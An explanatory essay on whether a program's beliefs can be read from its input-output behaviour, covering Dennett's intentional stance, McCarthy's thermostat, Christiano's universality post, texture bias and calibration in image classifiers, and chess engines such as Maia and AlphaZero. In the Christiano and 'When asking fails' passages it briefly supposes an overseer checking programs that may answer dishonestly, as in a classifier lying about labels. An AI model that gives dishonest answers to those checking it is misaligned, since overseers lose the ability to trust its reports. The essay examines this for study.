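# Ascribing beliefs to computations from their input-output behaviour

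## Treating a program as if it had beliefs

Belief ascription is the practice of describing something by what it takes to be true. People say that a neighbour believes the shop is open, or that a dog believes there is a squirrel up the tree. They also say that a chess engine believes a line of play wins, or that an image classifier believes a photograph shows a dog. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least the 1970s about when such descriptions are appropriate. Part of the argument is about whether someone who knew a program's output for every input could work out from that alone what the program believes.

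Quicksort sorts a list of numbers by picking one as a dividing point, moving smaller numbers to its left and larger ones to its right, and repeating this on each side until the whole list is in order. Given 6 and 5, it returns 5, 6. We could say that it believes 5 is less than 6, since its output respects that fact. We could also say that it wants the larger numbers first but has the order of the numbers backwards, so it believes 5 is larger than 6. The second description is perverse, but it fits every list the program will ever sort, because reversing both the goal and the belief leaves the predicted output unchanged.

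In the comments on Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), a blog post about how to compare what different computations know, one reader asked for a simple, transparent algorithm to which anybody could meaningfully ascribe a belief. Another suggested quicksort, with the belief that 5 is less than 6. The first reader was not satisfied, and asked whether a program that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition, and whether a program that converts GIF images to JPEG has a belief about which format is better.

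A computation is any program that takes inputs and returns outputs, whether or not it resembles a mind. Its input-output behaviour is what it would return for every possible input, regardless of how it gets there. Quicksort and a program that tries every possible ordering until it finds a sorted one have the same input-output behaviour, though the second would take far longer on long lists. A belief is a state of taking some claim to be true. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow. A utility function gives each outcome a number representing how much an agent wants it. For a chess player, it might be 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

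An ascription procedure is a rule that takes a computation and returns a set of beliefs to ascribe to it. "Assume that the program wants ascending order, and find the beliefs that would make its output the right choice" is an ascription procedure. So is the same rule with "descending" in place of "ascending". The two procedures return contradictory beliefs about 5 and 6 when applied to quicksort.

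### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of what people do when they ascribe beliefs to machines. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagined a person who plays chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies for predicting the move, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, the player works out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, and follows the input energy through the circuits until the type strikes the paper. This would work in principle and is hopeless in practice, except for breakdowns: it takes very little physics to predict that an unplugged computer will not reply. From the design stance, the player ignores the hardware, assumes that every part does its job, and steps through the program's instructions. People take the same attitude to an alarm clock,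 which they expect to ring at the set hour without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as a rational agent, supposes that it has certain information and certain goals, and asks which move would best serve those goals in the light of that information. ("Intentional" is a philosopher's term here. It describes states that are about something, as a belief may be about the weather.)

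The intentional stance is the riskiest of these because it assumes that the machine is both well designed and working properly. Dennett still thought it was the only practical way to predict the best chess computers of 1971, which had become too complex for even their designers to follow from the program. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a later summary of his position, applies the stances to a housekeeping robot, which an observer can model by its gears, by its processor, memory and user interface, or by its beliefs, desires and goals.

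Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, proposed that an observer should ascribe to a system the beliefs it ought to have, which are mostly the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The observer ascribes desires in the same way, starting for people with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie or a misperception. The observer thus reasons from a system's situation and purpose to its beliefs and desires, and from those to its behaviour. Someone who has only the behaviour must infer the beliefs and desires from it, and nothing in the method ensures that only one set fits.

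Dennett pointed out in 1971 that we can infer a creature's beliefs from its behaviour only if we already know its desires, and vice versa. He thought this circularity was unavoidable, but he constrained the attributions by appealing to the creature's evident survival needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection had designed it well. Quicksort behaves regularly, but it has no needs or evolutionary history. For a chess computer, the rules of the game can take the place of needs, provided the observer is right to think the machine is trying to win.

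Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but holds that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can discern it, and that only the stance's success in prediction can confirm it. His position takes something from two opposing views. On one common view, whether a person has a certain belief is an internal matter, like whether the person has a certain virus, and an observer can at best make good guesses about it. On the other, it depends on who is judging, like whether the person has style. Dennett illustrates his position with Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict Wall Street particle by particle. They foresee the exact finger movements of a broker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. If they do not also see that countless other movements, by other people, would have affected the market in just the same way, they have missed a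 real pattern, which an observer can pick out only by describing people in terms of beliefs and desires.

This standard risks counting everything as a believer. Dennett observed that the lectern in his lecture room behaves exactly as a rational agent would if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. He excludes the lectern because the ascription yields no new predictions. Everyone already knew that it would stay put, and chose the beliefs to fit. Dennett defines a believer as a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity, and holds that such a system has a particular belief if its best, most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

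On this view, two rival interpretations of a system may do about equally well, and Dennett accepts that both patterns may then really be there. He thought radically different interpretations of equal merit were important in theory but negligible in practice. However, he was talking about human beings, the largest and most complex intentional systems he knew of, so his claim does not extend to a sorting program.

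### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, came to similar views from engineering. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered the ascription useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or helps them repair or improve it.

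He thought that ascribing beliefs to a machine is most straightforward when people fully know how it works, but most useful when they know little about how it works. Ascribing beliefs can be useful even when people have a complete listing of the program, because its state at a given moment is usually hard to observe and a simulation of the program in its environment may run a billion times too slowly. For example, if a shared computer won't run someone's job, the operating system may believe that the user has just had a turn or has run out of quota. A technician can often test such guesses with little knowledge of the code.

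McCarthy's thermostat is at the other extreme. It turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on. The thermostat doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", since those words belong to the language of the person describing it. McCarthy grants that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat, but he insists that they are legitimate, partly, he admits, to provoke people who consider such talk sloppy.

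One could instead ascribe to the thermostat a belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. McCarthy was unsure which description was better, though he preferred to include a belief about the actual temperature if the thermometer might be wrong. Dennett noted that the same control mechanism, with different sensors and switches, could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so perhaps it believes only that some A is too F. He expected the range of possible interpretations to narrow as a designer gave the device more senses and more things to do, until only one was left in practice, though never in principle.

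McCarthy also said what would make one ascription better than another. He wrote B(s, p) for the statement that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He doubted that anyone could give a general definition of B outright, so he listed criteria for judging any B that somebody might propose:

- The beliefs should include the more obvious consequences of one another, and should be as consistent as possible.
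- They should change in a reasonable way, and not too rapidly, as the machine's state changes.
- Together with the goals that the interpreter ascribes, they should make the machine's behaviour somewhat rational.
- If the machine makes assertions, these should be among its beliefs, unless the interpreter also ascribes to it a goal that involves lying.
- If a smaller set of beliefs accounts for the same behaviour and the same changes of state as a larger set that contains it, the smaller one is better.

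The preference for fewer beliefs ensures that a stone has none, and it would presumably do the same for Dennett's lectern. McCarthy acknowledged that the criteria together do not guarantee a unique B, but he expected little trouble in practice. He compared the problem to codebreaking, where nobody proves that a decipherment is the only one possible, yet two different solutions almost never turn up except for very short messages.

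The comparison with codebreaking works well for rich systems but poorly for quicksort. A longer message helps a codebreaker because a wrong key eventually produces nonsense, but the upside-down reading of quicksort fits a million sorted lists as well as it fits one. As long as the program has no beliefs about numbers beyond their order, that reading is as consistent, economical and rational as the ordinary one. McCarthy's B also depends on the machine's internal state, which input-output behaviour leaves out. He distrusted purely behavioural definitions of mental qualities because one quality can keep another from showing, as when someone thinks a colleague is thick-headed but is too polite to say so.

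### Three questions about one program

Arguments about thermostats and chess computers often conflate three questions. The first is whether the program really has beliefs, which some hold is impossible unless it contains internal representations of what it believes. The second is whether ascribing beliefs to the program helps anyone predict what it will do. The third is whether its behaviour determines which beliefs to ascribe.

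In 1971, Dennett set aside doubts about whether a chess computer really has beliefs, because the calculation is the same whether one speaks of beliefs, "belief-analogues" or stored information. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* similarly recommends asking how well the intentional stance models a system for a given observer, instead of whether the system is an agent. That is sensible advice about prediction, but successful prediction does not settle which beliefs a program has. Both readings of quicksort predict its output perfectly, yet they ascribe different beliefs about whether 5 is less than 6. Conversely, someone might prove that a program's behaviour, under certain assumptions, is compatible with only one set of beliefs, and a sceptic could accept the proof and still deny that the program believes anything. The question from here on is whether behaviour determines the beliefs. This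 question arises for anyone who ascribes beliefs, whatever they think a belief is.

Christiano wanted to know whether an overseer, a question-answering system that people might use to check another program, could be better informed than any simpler computation, a property he called universality. One can find out what the overseer believes by asking it questions and treating its answers as its beliefs. But the program being checked could be anything, including one that does not answer questions or does not answer them honestly, so he needed ways to ascribe beliefs to arbitrary computations.

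He sketched three as aids to a definition, not as methods anyone could run efficiently on a real program. He did not claim that they would agree.

The simplest method is to infer a computation's beliefs from its answers. The interpreter encodes questions as inputs and treats the outputs as the computation's opinions, or looks for beliefs about hidden facts that would explain those outputs. For example, if the interpreter gives quicksort 6 and 5 and treats the leftmost number in the output as its answer to "which is smaller?", then under this interpretation quicksort believes that 5 is smaller.

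An interpreter can also ascribe beliefs to a computation based on its choices. The interpreter assumes that the computation is trying to achieve a goal and asks what it must believe for its outputs to make sense as attempts at that goal. For example, if quicksort is trying to put smaller numbers first and it puts 5 before 6, it must believe that 5 is less than 6.

The last procedure is to check how the output depends on facts. Quicksort returned [5, 6] and presumably would have returned [6, 5] if 5 had not been less than 6, so in some sense it knows which number is less.

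All of them lead to the same modest belief, and each needs something that the sorted lists don't provide: a code for turning lists into answers, a goal, or a way to make sense of supposing that 5 might not have been less than 6.

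## Reading an image classifier's beliefs from its answers

To read a program's beliefs from its answers, an interpreter has to translate a question into an input and the output back into an answer. For a question-answering system that works in English, this takes no effort. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano gives the example of asking such a system whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13). If it returns "probably, though it's hard to be sure", we ascribe that opinion to it.

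An image classifier needs more translation. It takes a photograph and returns a list of numerical scores in a fixed order. Someone has to supply a table that pairs each score with a label, such as the fifth with "dog", and people treat the label with the highest score as the classifier's answer. Someone also has to supply the question, since the input is only a photograph. The question could be "What is this?" or "What would people call this?", and the input and output would be the same.

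One variant looks for hidden beliefs behind the answers. Suppose a classifier returns "dog" whenever a photograph contains a certain curve, such as the edge of a floppy ear. We could then say it believes that the curve is there and that things with such curves are usually dogs. This variant can ascribe beliefs that the program has no label for, but the interpreter needs a theory of how the hidden facts lead to the answers, and a different theory will produce different hidden beliefs.

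### What "dog" might mean

When a classifier returns "dog" for a photograph of a spaniel, it might believe that this is a dog, that people would label the picture "dog", or that the picture has a dog-like texture, such as fur. These beliefs would produce the same answers on nearly all ordinary photographs, so an interpreter needs unusual ones to tell them apart.

A photograph of a wolf that most people would take for a husky doesn't settle whether a classifier's answers express beliefs about the animal or about what people would call it. If the classifier returns "dog", it may correctly believe that people would say "dog", or it may share their false belief that the animal is a dog.

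Texture seems easier to test, because an experimenter can give an object the wrong texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through many layers of small filters. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a second, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these pictures across 16 categories, using only objects and textures that all four networks had recognised when shown separately. Human observers saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category. They were told that there was no right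 or wrong answer.

When people chose either the shape category or the texture category, they chose shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose shape 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50's top label for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant". The researchers then trained a network of the same design on a version of ImageNet in which they had repainted every photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. This network chose shape 81% of the time. Two networks with the same design can therefore both label an ordinary photograph "cat" while relying on different features of it.

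In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) questioned how much these networks rely on texture. They pointed out that the style transfer had spread texture across the background as well as the object, so the images gave the networks more evidence of texture than of shape. The transferred texture also contained pieces of outline. The human observers had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

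Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They smoothed away texture while keeping edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt the shape of small parts. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of the original. CLIP is a network that learned by matching pictures with text.

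| | Texture smoothed | Overall shape disrupted | Small parts disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP (ViT version) | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

On these figures, "this has dog-like parts" describes the older ResNet-50 better than "this has dog-like texture", and CLIP's results are close to the human pattern. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge flaws in the method. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling creates new edges where the squares meet.

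Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only which evidence the network uses, and the evidence for a belief isn't the same as its content. People recognise dogs largely by shape, but nobody concludes that they believe only "this has a dog-like shape". Dennett's rule of ascribing mostly true beliefs doesn't reliably identify the content either. It favours the texture reading when the network labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", because the cat does have an elephant's texture. But the same rule would imply that someone who mistakes a rope for a snake believes only that it looks like a snake. We can tell that the person believes more than that because they jump back, whereas a classifier gives us no such evidence because it does nothing with its label after returning it.

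### How the question and the decoding change the answer

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a problem in how researchers had translated the outputs. The texture test counts only a few categories. If a network's top three labels are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order, and the test counts only cats and dogs, the network's answer is recorded as "cat", although its top label was "rabbit". On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, ImageNet-trained CNNs gave the shape category 20% of the time and the texture category 30% of the time under the restricted list. With every label allowed, the figures fell to 4% and 21%, so for about three-quarters of the pictures the networks' top label was neither category.

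This kind of failure also doesn't show up in the usual score, which is only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers. Kim and colleagues note that a network scores the same whether it gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2%, or the shape 80% and the texture 20%. An interpreter who sees only the ratio might ascribe firm beliefs about shape to a network that hardly recognises anything.

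A vision-language model takes a picture together with a written question, so the interpreter can vary the question as well. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on the same kind of picture and found that most favoured shape, though less strongly than people do. Rewording the prompt alone could lower the share of shape answers to 49% or raise it to 72%, without much effect on accuracy. The model's beliefs about the picture need not have changed, since a person looking at the elephant-skinned cat might also answer "cat" to one question and "elephant" to another, and be right both times.

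### Networks that agree on the test and differ elsewhere

An interpreter rarely has a program's output for every possible input. For an image classifier, they usually have its labels on a few thousand photographs held out from training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how much about a classifier such a record leaves undetermined. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. All 50 had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet's held-out photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

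Despite this, two of the networks gave different labels to 16% of those photographs on average. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, they disagreed on 51%. Some of the increase comes from the choice of categories, since the networks disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs from the categories that ObjectNet covers. Larger networks trained on much more data disagreed less, but they also disagreed more on ObjectNet (25.3%) than on ImageNet (6.4%). D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data.

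The problem persists. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that in medical imaging, differences between seeds mean researchers need more evidence to claim that one model beats another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across only ten seeds for certified robustness, a proven guarantee that small changes to an input will not change the label. An earlier study by Picard found a standard deviation of 0.1% for ImageNet accuracy across 50 seeds.

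So an explanation of why a classifier returns "dog" can fit every held-out photograph and fail on the next one. More photographs help, and a complete record of inputs and outputs would distinguish any two networks that ever behave differently. But even a complete record would not settle what "dog" means, because the wolf photograph is compatible with both readings no matter how many other photographs the interpreter adds.

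### Scores and credences

Classifiers usually return a number with each label, and it is tempting to read that number as a credence. The network first computes a raw score for each label, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For two labels with raw scores a and b, the number for the first label is

e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T)),

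where T is a positive number called the temperature. Suppose that "dog" has a raw score of 2 and "cat" has 0. At temperature 1, the formula gives "dog" 0.88. At temperature 2 it gives 0.73, and at very high temperatures it approaches 0.5. "Dog" comes out ahead every time. If the program returns only the label, its behaviour is therefore compatible with any credence in "dog" above one half. If it also returns the number, we know which temperature its designers chose, but we still don't know whether the number measures how strongly the program believes anything.

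We can give the numbers a meaning by comparing them with how often the classifier is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier calibrated if, for example, 80 out of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. To measure calibration error, they group predictions by confidence and average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its size. The networks they tested were mostly overconfident. They corrected this by choosing the temperature that best fitted a set of labelled examples, which cut the calibration error of one ImageNet network from 5.48% to 1.86% without changing any of its predicted labels.

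*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models tend to be underconfident on the kind of photographs they were trained on, so their confidence often needs to be corrected upward. An interpreter who learned in 2017 to lower every network's confidence would now make many of the numbers worse. The paper also found that a more accurate model can be worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 9.4%, while a Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 3.8%.

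Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so it doesn't determine what a classifier believes about a particular photograph. If half of all photographs show dogs and half show cats, a program that returns "dog, 0.5" every time is perfectly calibrated. So is a program that identifies every animal correctly with confidence 1. Calibration also depends on where the photographs come from. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration error rose for every model when the images differed from those in training, even after temperature correction. D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks for diagnosing eye disease that differed only in their random seed. The networks' calibration was nearly identical on images from four types of camera used in training, but clearly different on images from a fifth, new type.

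The right temperature also depends on which claim the confidence is about. Suppose that 70% of people would label a blurry picture "cat" and 30% "dog". The right confidence that most people would choose "cat" is 1, and the right confidence that a randomly chosen person would do so is 0.7. Both claims are about what people would say, not about whether the animal is a cat. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, fitted temperatures for both claims to the same ResNet-50, using small images that many people had labelled. The best temperature was 2.03 for the majority label and 3.18 for individual people's labels. With raw scores of 2 and 0, these temperatures would give confidences of 0.73 and 0.65 in the higher-scoring label. In a simpler artificial example, Tao and colleagues found that correcting the temperature for the majority label reduced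 the error on that label from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error on individual labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

It is also unclear whether a corrected number belongs to the classifier. If a weather forecaster keeps saying 90% and it rains on 70% of those days, we say that she is overconfident, meaning that her credence was 0.9 and should have been lower. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, we subtract two degrees but don't say that it has a mistaken belief. If the classifier is like the forecaster, the original 0.88 is its credence and the corrected number is ours, but if it is like the thermometer, the original number was only a signal and we use the correction to interpret it. The scores and the accuracy figures are the same in both cases. The same doubt applies to the probabilities that language models state in words.

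### When asking fails

Christiano thought the question-and-answer procedure was good enough for a system whose answers people intend to rely on. He did not offer it as a general account of belief, and he named several cases that it gets wrong.

A native Spanish speaker who is questioned in English may know the answers and still say nothing useful. An interpreter who took the answers literally would conclude that the speaker has no beliefs. Asking in Spanish would fix this, but the interpreter has to know which language to use. With an arbitrary program, we may not know how to encode the question, or whether any encoding would work.

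A classifier's answers may also be dishonest, as a person's can be. If a classifier returns "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, it may mistake each animal for the other, it may be lying, or the interpreter may have swapped two entries in the table of labels. McCarthy's exception for machines with a goal that involves lying doesn't help here, because applying it requires a view of the machine's goals, which the answers alone don't supply.

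A bilingual system might call a mushroom safe when people ask in English and poisonous when they ask in Spanish. Christiano suggests ascribing two sets of beliefs, one for each language, without deciding which set is the real one. He also allows ascribing separate beliefs to parts of a program. A part that arranges data in memory might have beliefs about how the rest of the program will use that data, even if the program as a whole has none on the subject. Ascribing beliefs conditionally avoids contradictions, but the interpreter has to decide how finely to divide the conditions. If every input counts as its own condition, the ascribed beliefs just list the system's answers without explaining them.

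Finally, the interpreter's language may be unable to express some questions. Christiano notes that a system's beliefs about such questions, together with its other beliefs, may still have consequences that people can ask about. Suppose a system can only predict which households in a town will fall ill, and it picks exactly those that draw water from one pump. We could infer that it has a belief about the pump, though none of its answers mention water. But if those households also share a sewer, the belief might be about the sewer.

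## Reading a chess engine's beliefs from its moves

A chess engine's move is a choice, unlike a classifier's label, so an interpreter can ask why the engine would make it. In Dennett's example, people explain that the computer will not take your knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook, and it doesn't want that. This explanation ascribes both a belief and a desire. Christiano's procedure for choices assumes the desire, such as winning the game, and infers the belief.

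Decision theory, the study of rational choice, supplies a formula for this. For each legal move a in a position s, the interpreter calculates

EU(a) = Σ P(o | s, a) × U(o),

where o is a possible result of the game (a win, a draw or a loss), P(o | s, a) is the engine's credence that the game will end in o if it plays a, and U(o) is the utility of that result. The sign Σ means that we multiply the credence by the utility for each result and add up the products. The total is the move's expected utility, and a rational engine plays a move with the highest total. The interpreter knows the position and the move, supplies U, and looks for credences that make the chosen move at least as good as every alternative.

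For example, an engine that could force a draw might instead sacrifice a rook for an attack that will either win or lose the game. Let p be its credence that the attack wins. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, the attack has an expected utility of p and the draw has an expected utility of 0.5, so choosing the attack implies that p is at least 0.5. If a draw would be enough to win the tournament, a draw is worth as much as a win, and the sacrifice makes sense only if p is 1. If the engine must win the game to win the tournament, a draw is worth nothing, and the sacrifice makes sense whatever p is. Even when we know the goal, a single move usually gives us only a range for p.

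### What a pawn is worth in free moves

Christiano mentions "a pawn is worth 3 tempi" as the kind of general belief that we might infer in this way. A tempo is a turn's worth of time, so a player who gains two tempi has in effect made two free moves. Suppose that an engine takes a pawn when the alternative is two tempi, but takes four tempi when the alternative is a pawn. Let x be the amount by which it believes an extra pawn raises its expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and let t be the same for a tempo. If the engine wants to win, its choices imply that

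x > 2t and 4t > x.

Together these give 4t > 2t, so t is positive, and dividing by t shows that x/t lies between 2 and 4. The engine believes that pawns and free moves both help it, and that a pawn helps two to four times as much as a free move. Further choices, such as one between a pawn and three free moves, would narrow the range. The calculation assumes that the fourth free move is worth as much as the first and that nothing else differs between the options, which is rarely true in real positions.

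If the engine wants to lose, it prefers whatever lowers its score the most, so the inequalities become x < 2t and 4t < x. Both t and x must then be negative, but x/t still lies between 2 and 4. The same choices now imply that the engine believes pawns and free moves are bad for it, and that a pawn is two to four times as bad as a free move. This is a numerical version of the upside-down reading of quicksort. In both cases, a change in the assumed goal is offset by a change in the ascribed beliefs, and this is not limited to sorting or chess.

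If the engine wants to play as a human would, we can assign a utility of 1 to the move a person would make and 0 to any other. The expected utility of a move is then the engine's credence that a person would make it. Its choices show that it thinks people are more likely to take a pawn than two tempi, and more likely to take four tempi than a pawn. They don't show whether pawns help anyone win. If the engine also believes that people are trying to win, we can conclude that it thinks people value a pawn at two to four tempi, though it might think they are wrong.

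### Engines that try to win and engines that imitate people

*Towards formalizing universality* gives imitation as an alternative goal for a chess program and acknowledges that most such alternatives will be rather crazy. Imitation isn't crazy, because people have built engines to do it.

AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish were all designed to win at chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that works on the same principles. In both, a neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search explores what might follow. Stockfish, the most successful engine in computer championships, uses a faster evaluation and searches far more positions.

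In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained an AlphaZero-type network, Maia, to predict the next move a person would make. Maia has nine versions, for players rated from 1100 to 1900 on the chess site Lichess, where the average is about 1500. Each version was trained on 12 million human games. Maia does not search ahead, because even a little search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

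The researchers gave different engines the same positions from human games and counted how often their moves agreed. The table shows the results for one version of Maia, a strong version of Leela, and Stockfish limited to a search depth of 15. The first row shows how often each engine chose the same move as the human player.

| | Maia 1900 | Leela | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rated about 1900 | 52.9% | 46.0% | 41.1% |
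| Maia 1900 | – | 63% | 46% |
| Leela | 63% | – | 47% |

Leela and Stockfish are both trying to win and Maia is not, but Leela agreed with Maia more often than with Stockfish. This may be partly because Maia and Leela have similar networks. Still, it means that how often two engines agree doesn't tell us whether they have the same goal.

Maia and Leela both matched human moves more often when a position had only one good move, such as recapturing a piece. If both engines recapture a queen, we could say that each believes this is the best way to win, or that each believes a person would do the same. Blunders make it easier to tell whether an engine's goal is to win or to match people. Maia was better than Leela at predicting people's serious mistakes. When Maia plays such a mistake, we have to ascribe a false belief to it if we assume its goal is to win, but we can ascribe a true one if we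 assume its goal is to match people.

Maia's network also estimates the probability that the player to move will win, but Maia doesn't use this estimate to choose its move. If an interpreter assumes that Maia is trying to win, and infers from its moves how likely it thinks it is to win, the result could therefore contradict the network's estimate.

*Maia-2* (2024) presents a single model, trained on 169 million games, that imitates human players at all skill levels. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still treats the original Maia as the standard to beat. According to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), the language model GPT-3.5 also reliably continues a written record of a game with humanlike moves, although as far as the researchers knew, nobody had trained it to play chess. Its moves might express beliefs about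 what usually comes next in such records.

Even when an engine's goal is to win, its moves may depend on beliefs about its opponent. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes LeelaKnightOdds, a version of Leela tuned to start the game without one of its knights. It beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in a series of fast games. An engine that starts a knight down needs its opponent to make mistakes, so a move that people find hard to answer may work better than the best move against perfect play. Dennett made a similar point in 1971 when he wrote that, to predict his computer's moves, he might need to know whether it had information about his inability to see four moves ahead or his weakness for exchanging knights and bishops.

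### Piece values from AlphaZero's games

Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. AlphaZero's designers gave it no such list. Its network takes the whole position as input and returns an expected result between −1 and 1.

Tomašev and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, estimated piece values from games that AlphaZero had played against itself. For each of 10,000 positions, they counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side had than the other. They then predicted the result of the game from these differences alone, using the formula

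g = tanh(w₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅).

Here d₁ to d₅ are the differences in the number of each type of piece, w₁ to w₅ are weights for how much each difference matters, w₀ is a constant, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. They chose the weights that minimised the average of (z − g)², where z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). They then divided the weights by the pawn's, which gave 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

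Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating these values as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are longer than people's and don't capture the diversity of human play. Another problem with reading them as beliefs is that the weights come from the results of games, not from AlphaZero's choices. They show how well material predicted success in these games, and could do so even if AlphaZero misjudged what its rooks were worth. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) mention in *PAWN* that Pav applied a similar method in 2025 to a large sample of online games. Those games had many players, so the weights could not describe any single player's beliefs.

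Tomašev and colleagues also estimated piece values under altered rules. In one variant, a player wins by stalemating the opponent (leaving them with no legal move while not in check), which is normally a draw. The pieces move as before, but the estimated value of a rook falls from 5.63 to 4.76 pawns and that of a queen from 9.5 to 8.96. Some of the change may be noise, but the direction makes sense, because stalemate often lets a player who is one pawn behind draw. If stalemate wins, an extra pawn is worth more, so the other pieces are worth fewer pawns. An interpreter who is slightly wrong about what counts as winning may therefore also be wrong about what an engine should believe its pieces are worth.

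Tang and colleagues defined a piece's value in a particular position as the difference between Stockfish 17's evaluations with and without the piece. They calculated this for millions of pieces in grandmasters' games and trained a network to predict it. The network predicted a value of about 4.5 pawns for a black bishop when White's pawns blocked its diagonal, and 9.5 pawns when a bishop on the same square supported an attack. A simpler network, given only the piece's type, colour and square, predicted about 5.4 for both bishops. So even if an engine "believes" that a bishop is worth 3.33 pawns, that figure can only be an average over many positions. The method also uses the evaluations that Stockfish displays, not its moves, so it is closer to collecting self-reports than to observing behaviour.

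### When the engine is wrong

If an engine that we take to be trying to win plays a losing move, it may have falsely believed the move was good, or it may have stopped searching before it found the flaw. We may also be wrong about its goal. For example, Maia imitates human players, so it would be a mistake to treat its imitation of a human blunder as a failed attempt to win.

Sometimes a longer search corrects the mistake. *Chess AI* (2021) reports a test of Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position that White can win. At a search depth of 30, the engine put Black ahead by 2.84 pawns. By depth 39, its evaluation had reversed. We could treat the search depth as part of the input and ascribe one belief at depth 30 and another at depth 39, much as Christiano ascribes different beliefs to a bilingual system depending on the language.

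Fortresses are harder to explain in this way. A fortress is an arrangement of the weaker side's pieces that the stronger side can't break through, however much extra material it has. McShane describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish rated its position against Leela as an almost certain win. Leela gave up its queen and built a fortress, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a fortress in an earlier game. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still put the stronger side seven pawns ahead, and its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. A three-pawn advantage normally means a better than 99% chance of winning. The paper's own network, without any search, gave a 76.3% probability of a draw.

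An engine can misjudge a fortress and still play the right moves. The mathematician Roger Penrose published a position in which Black has far more material but can't use it, because its pieces are stuck behind the pawns. Friedel (2017), in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, reports that engines put Black 25 to 30 pawns ahead but defend perfectly when they play White. The defence isn't very hard, because all four of White's king moves draw, as a contributor to the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle* pointed out.

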